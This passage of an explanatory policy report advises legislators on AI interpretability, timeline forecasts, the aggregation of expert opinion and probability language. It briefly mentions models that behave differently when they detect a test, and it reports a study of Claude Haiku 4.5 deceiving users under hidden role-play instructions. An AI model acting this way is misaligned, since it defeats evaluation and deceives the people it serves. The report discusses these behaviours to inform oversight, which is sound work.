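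The 2026 results are some evidence against the pessimists. The J-lens can be run on large numbers of conversations to flag some for people to review. Circuit graphs would have been impractical for this because they take a researcher considerable time to read. But most of this evidence comes from one company studying its own models. Sharkey and colleagues warn in their review that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Batson and Jack Lindsey, two of the main researchers on the circuit-tracing papers, also co-wrote that review, so its criticisms come partly from people with a stake in the field's success.

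A third group thinks that regulators can do without interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues quote Krishnan's 2020 objection that researchers who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. If legislators worry that a model discriminates against some job applicants, for example, an inspector can submit matched applications and compare the results. Medicines regulators approve some drugs based on trials even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

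The comparison with medicine holds for failures common enough to appear in a trial, as long as the trial resembles real use. It does not hold for very rare failures or for models that behave differently when they detect a test, which no drug can do. A law that sets a maximum error rate can therefore rely on behavioural testing, but neither testing nor interpretability can yet satisfy a law that requires proof that a model has no hidden aim.

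### Three phrases that legislators hear

Advisers often call AI models a "black box". Even developers can't explain most of a model's answers, but the phrase is wrong if it suggests that nobody can look inside, since developers can read and change every number in a model. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite claim to a House of Lords inquiry, saying that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this false, and point out that the firm was using modest progress in interpretability to lobby against regulation. An adviser could more accurately tell a committee that developers can see everything inside a model but can explain only a small part of it.

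Models write one word or word-piece at a time, and in pre-training they learn by predicting text, but at least one model has been found to plan ahead as it writes. Saying that a model "just predicts the next word" leaves this out. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Changing those features at the line break changed how likely the model was to end on each word. They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined. A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* notes the similarity to the cosine example, where the model also started from the ending.

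Predicting the next word is not a low standard. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 does it better than people do. Describing models as next-word predictors also leaves out post-training.

"Grown, not built" is closer to how developers make models, but it understates how much control they have. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar comparison to evolution, which follows simple principles but produces very intricate organisms. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on 100 role-plays that contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they don't know how widely the technique will work. A company chooses a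 model's training data and rewards and decides to release it, but a legislator who hears that models are grown might conclude that nobody is responsible for how they turn out.

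## Forecasts and disagreement among experts

Testing a model or looking inside it gives evidence about a model that already exists. A minister planning power stations or setting up a new regulator also needs some idea of what AI will be able to do in 2030 or 2040, and has to rely on forecasts for that. Well-informed forecasters gave very different dates in 2026, partly because they were forecasting different things.

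### How forecasters arrive at a date

Some forecasters predict AI progress by extending a trend. One is AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people. It uses this method to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One version of the method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers.

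Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, meaning that engineers worked twice as fast with AI. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months. Growing from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

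Nobody has measured any of these inputs well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure for present uplift, and using that figure would push the date to 2030. The group also derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

AI Futures Project also extrapolates METR's time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views. Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own inputs for it.

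The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. FRI also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. The white paper cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years. This is a good reason to take their forecasts for next year seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict AI in 2050.

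Members of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus post predictions and update them as news arrives. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an independent online publication, reported in February that Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. By July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The first date had moved six months later and the second nine months earlier, so an adviser who quoted only one could report either a delay or an acceleration.

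### The fast and slow views of 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that an automated coder will exist. They made these changes after seeing METR's time horizons grow faster than expected and coding agents become much more useful. By August, the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again.

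The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, if it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

| | AI Futures Project | FRI's expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| What it forecasts | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human programmers | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
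| Median date | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), as of April | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Main condition | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Most of the panel agrees that such AI exists |
| Source of the figure | Named forecasters using a shared model | Median of many separate answers |

The gap between 2028 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because FRI's definition is much stricter. It requires AI to do better than humans on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could replace programmers years before it met that standard.

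The faster dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which is easy to miss. AI Futures Project made this explicit only in August, after realising that it had never been clear on the point. If a government restricts AI development and an automated coder arrives late, the forecast will not have been wrong. Legislators who treat 2028 as a fixed deadline overlook that their own decisions could change the date.

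The two groups do disagree about the pace of progress, as their forecasts on METR's scale show. FRI's median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Kokotajlo thought in April that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take about a year, at the same success rate, and he expected such a coder in mid-2028. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, so he expected AI to handle tasks about 250 times longer, and to do so sooner.

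Forecasters disagree partly because they differ on whether AI will speed up its own development. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out arguments on both sides. AI could help engineers test ideas faster. But shortages of energy or of compute for experiments could limit the benefit, and new ideas may become harder to find. They also note that training a model to reason about one kind of task may not help it much with others.

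### What "experts say 2050" leaves out

FRI asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that general AI exists. The median expert said 80%. FRI then asked when this would happen if it did, and the date of 2050 comes from that second question. The overall chance that it happens by a given year is the first probability multiplied by the chance, if it happens at all, that it happens by that year.

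| By the end of | Chance if general AI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance that general AI arrives by 2050. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Summarizing this as "experts say 2050" also leaves out a one-in-five chance that general AI arrives by 2039 and another one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive this century, both of which might matter to an official planning a pension system.

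The 40% is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three experts answer the first question with 100%, 80% and 10%, and the second with 20%, 50% and 90% by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which again multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances are 20%, 40% and 9%, and the median of those is 20%. To get an exact figure, FRI would have to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median.

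FRI's first question is also about what the panel will believe, which is slightly different from what will be true. An earlier question of this type was about what share of the panel would eventually judge that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who thinks rapid progress is impossible may still expect a tenth of the panel to say it has happened, so the share they predict isn't the probability they assign to rapid progress. In comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, readers discussed an error over this kind of question and thanked FRI for revising its report.

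A forecast's definitions also need checking. The main text of FRI's 2026 article compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote compares it with "the top human performance". A staff member who copied the footnote would attach the panel's date to a more demanding achievement than the one in the main text.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

FRI's experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In the spring 2026 survey, FRI asked how long a software task any model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

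The experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks also looks late. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or less than ten months even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey, which also found that benchmark results had improved faster than most of the forecasters had predicted.

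These misses are a reason to expect the next benchmark results sooner than the panel does. They are weaker evidence about 2050. Benchmarks measure the tasks that are easiest to score, and a panel could underestimate the pace of progress on those while correctly judging how long AI will take to master every office job. The panel's broader views have also changed only a little. FRI asked about AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

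*AI 2027*, by contrast, has overestimated the pace of AI progress. In August, AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from its estimate of about 65% in April. Part of the increase may be due to the group removing some older predictions from the comparison. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group says apparently hasn't happened. AI Futures Project chose the measures and graded itself, though few organisations publish any such comparison.

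The group's forecasters never claimed that the story would come true in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one is more useful for thinking through what might happen. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of being entirely right. The year in *AI 2027*'s title was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A policymaker who saw only the title would probably not have guessed that both medians were later than 2027.

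### Averages and splits

A headline such as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presents a panel with very different opinions as a single "average expert". FRI's panel was sharply split, for example, over whether by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with a large cash prize attached. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter put it at around 10% or less.

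The result also depends on who is on the panel. That survey's 277 experts included 97 people from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. If these groups hold different views, a panel with more computer scientists and fewer think-tank staff could produce a different median without anyone changing their mind.

The method of averaging matters most when the probabilities are small. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A "concerned" group put the chance at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The ordinary average of these figures is 12.6%, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1.6%.

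Averaging forecasts can still be useful, because some of the forecasters' errors cancel out and because an official who sees only a list of opinions can pick the most convenient one. But experts who read the same papers may all be wrong in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of opinion alongside the central estimate, by shading the area that covers the middle half of the experts' answers. It also argues against publishing several headline results from one survey, because readers can choose between them. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked separately when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation. AI Impacts found that people quoted the results for tasks far more often.

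*Futures of Intelligence* gives the survey's median date as 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. AI Impacts combines the two into one estimate, which prevents selective quotation. But a reader who saw only the combined date would not learn that a change of wording had moved the answer by 69 years, which is a strong reason to distrust any precise date from the survey. An adviser can give the central estimate, the range covering the middle half and the wording of the question in three sentences.

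### Belief and plausibility

Showing the range of expert forecasts doesn't reveal what each expert meant by a number. In his brief, Lohn argues that a single probability mixes chance with lack of knowledge, and that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from lack of knowledge. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

A six-sided die has a star on one of the three sides you have seen, and its other three sides are hidden. Lohn's "Belief" measures how certain you can be, on the evidence, that a star will come up. Here it is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. His "Plausibility" measures how far the evidence allows that a star could come up. Here it is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. If someone asks for the probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides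 has a star, but this assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, you would say 5/12.

Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, Plausibility is the first plus the third, and the probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two.

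Two experts can both say 0.25 and mean very different things. An expert whose view is [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to have all the relevant evidence, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert whose view is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. More research would be of little use to a government that trusted the first expert, but very useful to one that trusted the second.

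The same method can show where experts disagree. Lohn calculates that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they thought they didn't know. He doesn't claim that this describes the groups, and other evidence suggests that their beliefs do differ. The concerned group was influenced by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly.

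### Objections to the method

This approach belongs to evidence theory, or Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics with well-known problems. The most serious one for policymakers is that analysts must choose how to combine the experts' judgments, and that choice can affect the result more than the judgments themselves. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe.

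| What the rest of each expert's view means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which Yager's rule counts as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the weight on catastrophe rises to 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that some combinations produce paradoxes.

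Dempster's rule for combining experts' judgments can produce a paradox when the experts almost completely disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that general AI will arrive before 2030 and gives 1% to the 2030s. Another is 99% sure that it will arrive after 2060 and also gives 1% to the 2030s. The 2030s are the only period to which both give any probability, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and assigns a 100% probability to general AI arriving then, even though both experts think this very unlikely.

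Lohn's formula for probability also gives odd results when there is no evidence against something. An expert with a view of [0.001, 0, 0.999] knows almost nothing, but the formula gives a probability of 100%. High Plausibility figures could also mislead legislators, who may hear that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" and think it is almost certain, when the figure mostly measures ignorance. Lohn expects some of these numbers to look alarming and thinks they may motivate more aggressive policy.

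He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities. Experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He prefers the method because it communicates more clearly. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, agrees that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

Policymakers can get much of the benefit without the mathematics. Lohn recommends that they keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two experts who gave a probability of 0.25 would answer these questions very differently, and a committee could see that without a combination rule.

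### Four scenarios without probabilities

The OECD paper offers policymakers four scenarios for 2030 and declines to say how likely each one is.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed growth in the length of software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support | Doubles once, then stops |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
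| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Doubles every seven months |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% in the last row is fairly arbitrary, and show that the forecast depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration at all in 2037. The differences are large because the reductions compound. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits within about 23 months.

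The first scenario went out of date quickly, at least for software. The paper used information up to October 2025, when the leading model completed 26-minute tasks 80% of the time. A stall after one more doubling would have left AI at 52 minutes. In March 2026, a month after the paper came out, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 10 minutes. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario described.

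Experts consulted for the OECD paper gave expectations for 2030 that matched its second and third scenarios, although all of them thought a wide range was possible. An official who read only the four scenario descriptions would miss this evidence about likelihood. The nine interviewees included Yoshua Bengio, and the International AI Safety Report's writing team also gave input, so the paper isn't independent of that report.

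The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without assessing how likely each is. It argues that scenarios help when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, because officials can test a policy against each one. The office chose its original five scenarios from 32 combinations, with experts voting for a diverse and informative set. AI progress slows in two of the current five, continues in two and takes off in one, but these counts don't indicate how likely each outcome is.

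A report that gives no probabilities can still make judgements about likelihood. The British report states as a key finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". None of its scenarios has progress stopping, whereas the OECD paper treats a plateau as plausible. A minister who read only the British report would have no reason to ask whether a policy would still make sense if progress stopped.

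Officials need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 1%. An official who reads that acceleration is "plausible" still has to judge whether the chance is above 1%, but doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 30%. People can also check numerical forecasts later, as FRI's and AI Futures Project's misses show. If a scenario's authors never called it likely, events can't prove them wrong, so nobody learns whether they have good judgement.

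### Readers who reject the numbers

Some people reject any precise probability for an event that has never happened. Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* argues that this causes many failed conversations. Some forecasters report an "inside view", the probability that follows from their own understanding of how AI will develop. Their listeners expect them to have also allowed for what is often called Knightian uncertainty, the flaws in that understanding that nobody can foresee. When the forecaster gives a 90% chance of human extinction, the listener thinks the forecaster is claiming to know more about the future than anyone could. They then argue about whether such confidence is ever justified, and the forecaster never gets to explain the reasons for the estimate.

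Ngo advises forecasters to describe their reasoning first, such as that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. Listeners can question that claim however much they allow for the unknown. If forecasters give a number, they should say whether it includes such an allowance. Ngo bases this advice on his experience of debates, and it has some support from the people who replied to him, but he doesn't test it on policymakers.

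One respondent suspects that the disagreement is often about more than wording, because people differ on how to reason about a technology without precedent. Another points out that doubting a pessimistic model makes the future look safer only if there is a separate reason to expect a good outcome. A third suggests naming the circumstances in which the forecast would fail. For the uplift forecast, an adviser could tell a committee, "If AI's help to programmers keeps growing as fast as we estimate, a leading company could value it above its entire human programming staff in about 2028. If that growth slows over the next year, our date is too early."

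## Putting uncertainty into words and numbers

If an adviser tells a committee that AI "could" replace a company's programmers around 2028, one member may think this means a remote chance and another an even chance. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists faced this problem long before AI advisers did, and they wrote standard scales that assign probability ranges to terms such as "likely".

### From a "serious possibility" to a scale

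In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. They had all agreed to the wording, but their odds ranged from 20% to 80%.

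Kent and a colleague tried attaching odds to 11 common phrases, but gave up because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty. Kent also wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision. He conceded that many readers will miss an exact meaning however carefully the analyst writes.

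Three later scales have official backing. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, set one for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick that British analysts use. The third is in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

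| Kent | US (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
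| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The same forecast can get different labels on these scales. The expert panel's answers implied roughly a 40% chance that general AI arrives by 2050. An American analyst would call that "unlikely", a British one "a realistic possibility" and a climate scientist "about as likely as not". An official who moves between departments, or reads both British and American papers, could take these for three different forecasts.

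The UK bands also have gaps, one of which contains 50%. The scale therefore has no term for the 50% chance that defines a median date, the most common kind of AI forecast. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", but the UK scale attaches a number to this one, so his objection does not apply to readers who know the number.

The IPCC's bands overlap. An event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so a reader who sees "likely" can't tell whether the authors meant 70% or 95%. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO both stop "likely" at 90%.

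Some phrases common in AI reports have a special meaning in intelligence work. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that it used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. When an AI company reports that it cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, the company means that its tests didn't settle the question. A reader used to intelligence reports may think the company is calling the danger remote, which it hasn't claimed.

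### Likelihood and confidence

A 50% forecast may come from thousands of trials or from a guess. A likelihood scale can't show this difference, which Lohn's Belief and Plausibility figures are meant to capture. All three organisations therefore let authors also state their confidence, meaning how good the evidence for the judgement is.

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that a confidence level isn't a probability, and that they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

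British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where they can, how to reduce that uncertainty. AI forecasts would probably score badly on changeability, however good the analyst was.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because sentences that combined them had confused senior readers, according to a National Intelligence University paper that the US government released in 2024. The paper found that even with the rule, agencies disagreed about what confidence meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also points out that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that one country will probably invade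 another, but not low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, since weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

American intelligence analysts have also tried giving percentages. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976, when the White House was unhappy with the quality of intelligence, by including percentages in two of its main report series. The agency used letters to show its confidence in the sources. It later dropped the experiment, although some of its reports still gave odds.

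Mastrandrea and colleagues match the precision of a statement to what is known, so they don't ask for a probability in every case. Reports on AI capabilities could use the same steps.

| What the experts know | What an IPCC author should give | A comparable AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | Ratings of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level | When "artificial general intelligence" will arrive |
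| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible | More compute and suitable text will improve a model's predictions |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, and the assumptions behind it | A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build |
| A range | Likelihood of the range if possible, otherwise confidence | Next year's time horizon |
| A probability or a full distribution | The probability or distribution, for which confidence should be high | A model's success rate on a task it has tried thousands of times |

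Most questions policymakers ask about AI belong in the upper rows, so an adviser who followed the IPCC strictly would rarely give a probability. That approach is defensible, but it leaves officials to guess the probability themselves.

### How readers interpret the terms

The scales work only if readers share the writers' definitions, and mostly they don't. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a common finding that each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but one means at least 50% by it and another at least 75%. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found that people in an early survey generally agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed a lot about other terms.

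Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and used a slider to mark the probability they thought the panel intended, along with the lowest and highest values it might have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to each term in the sentence, one the official range and the other a narrower one.

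| Term | Official meaning in 2007 | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, readers interpreted every strong term as closer to 50% than its official definition, and the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions hardly helped. Excluding "more likely than not", only 13.5% of the ranges people gave fell wholly within the official range when they could look it up, compared with 6.1% when they couldn't. Yet many organisations rely on a table of definitions near the front of a report.

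Putting the range in the sentence itself worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official meaning, down from 53%. The width of the range also affected how readers interpreted the terms. When shown the narrower range, they typically allowed a spread of 11 percentage points for "very likely" instead of 23.

The sample was small, and 60% of it were students. The researchers also rewrote some sentences, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as one saying that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. This may have confused people, although the team found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The main result has since held up well in a national American sample and then in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's interpretations again shifted towards the middle of the scale,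 and numbers again helped. In the American sample, people's politics affected how they read the words, but the numbers helped whatever their views. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research it reviewed unanimously criticises using verbal terms alone.

Budescu and colleagues recommend giving both the word and the numerical range each time, and matching the width of the range to the evidence. Two outcomes might both be "likely", one at 66% to 85% and the other at 80% to 90%. They also recommend defining the event. A reader who disagrees with "a large abrupt transition is very unlikely" may disagree about the odds or about what counts as large and abrupt. Weather forecasts can be unclear in the same way. People understand 70% well enough, but many aren't sure whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the share of the day, the share of the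 area or the chance of any measurable rain at the weather station. In the United States, it means the chance of any measurable rain at the station.

### Trust, and decisions by professionals

Many advisers worry that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Participants saw a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. One was a field experiment on the BBC News website, where the researchers varied the wording of a real story about labour-market figures. This let them test the effect on readers who had come for the news rather than to take part in a study.

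People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in whoever had produced them fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. An adviser therefore risks little trust by giving a range. Adding that the figure "may be somewhat higher or lower" risks a bit more and tells the reader less. The experiments tested members of the public rather than policymakers, and they used present facts, which people may treat differently from forecasts of a new technology.

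*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who read verbal ones. This contradicts a common argument against numbers, that they make a shaky judgement look solid and so encourage rash decisions.

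The same researchers found that when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, having to give a number made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. A numerical estimate therefore helps its reader, but it can also reveal that the person who made it is a weak forecaster. The researchers thought that training might correct the overconfidence. Until it does, it is reasonable to ask an adviser who offers percentages how their earlier estimates turned out.

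### Why experts leave the uncertainty out

Experts often avoid numbers, which is odd if numbers help readers and barely reduce trust. *Verbal probabilities* notes that intelligence agencies and doctors prefer words, often because words seem to suit vague knowledge and avoid an "illusion of rigor". In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes four kinds of reluctance and a remedy for each.

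Some experts think a number would imply more precision than they have, or that the uncertainty is too obvious to mention. Fischhoff replies that decision makers will guess if experts don't state the uncertainty, and he advises decision makers to show the expert how the decision depends on the answer. A minister could tell an adviser, "If this is more than 10% likely, I will fund a testing centre, and if it is less, I won't." The adviser then knows that the difference between 5% and 20% matters and the difference between 60% and 70% doesn't.

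Fischhoff tells experts who expect to be misunderstood that most people can draw the main message from a clear number, and that experts often blame the audience for failing to grasp a vague statement about a vaguely defined event. He suggests testing a message on a few people like the intended readers by asking them to put it in their own words, which would take an AI adviser an afternoon.

Experts may also fear that a boss who prefers bravado, or colleagues who don't want their field's weaknesses known, will punish them for candour. The decision maker has to protect them, partly by not blaming them afterwards for failing to foresee something nobody could have foreseen. Finally, some experts were never taught how to summarise what they don't know. For them, Fischhoff recommends standard methods, such as asking for a low value that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below and a high value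 that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If more than one outcome in ten falls outside such ranges over the years, the expert is overconfident.

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Fischhoff cites research showing that American rain forecasters are well calibrated and that foreign-policy experts are generally overconfident. Rain forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, but people forecasting AI in 2040 must wait years to check theirs.

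In a talk summarised in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the economist Charles Manski criticises policy experts who claim to know too much, a fault he calls "incredible certitude". His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for a bill's cost over ten years. Its staff know that the figure should have a range. Manski speculates that they leave it out because they think members of Congress couldn't cope with it, or because they don't want to disturb an arrangement that has given the office a good reputation.

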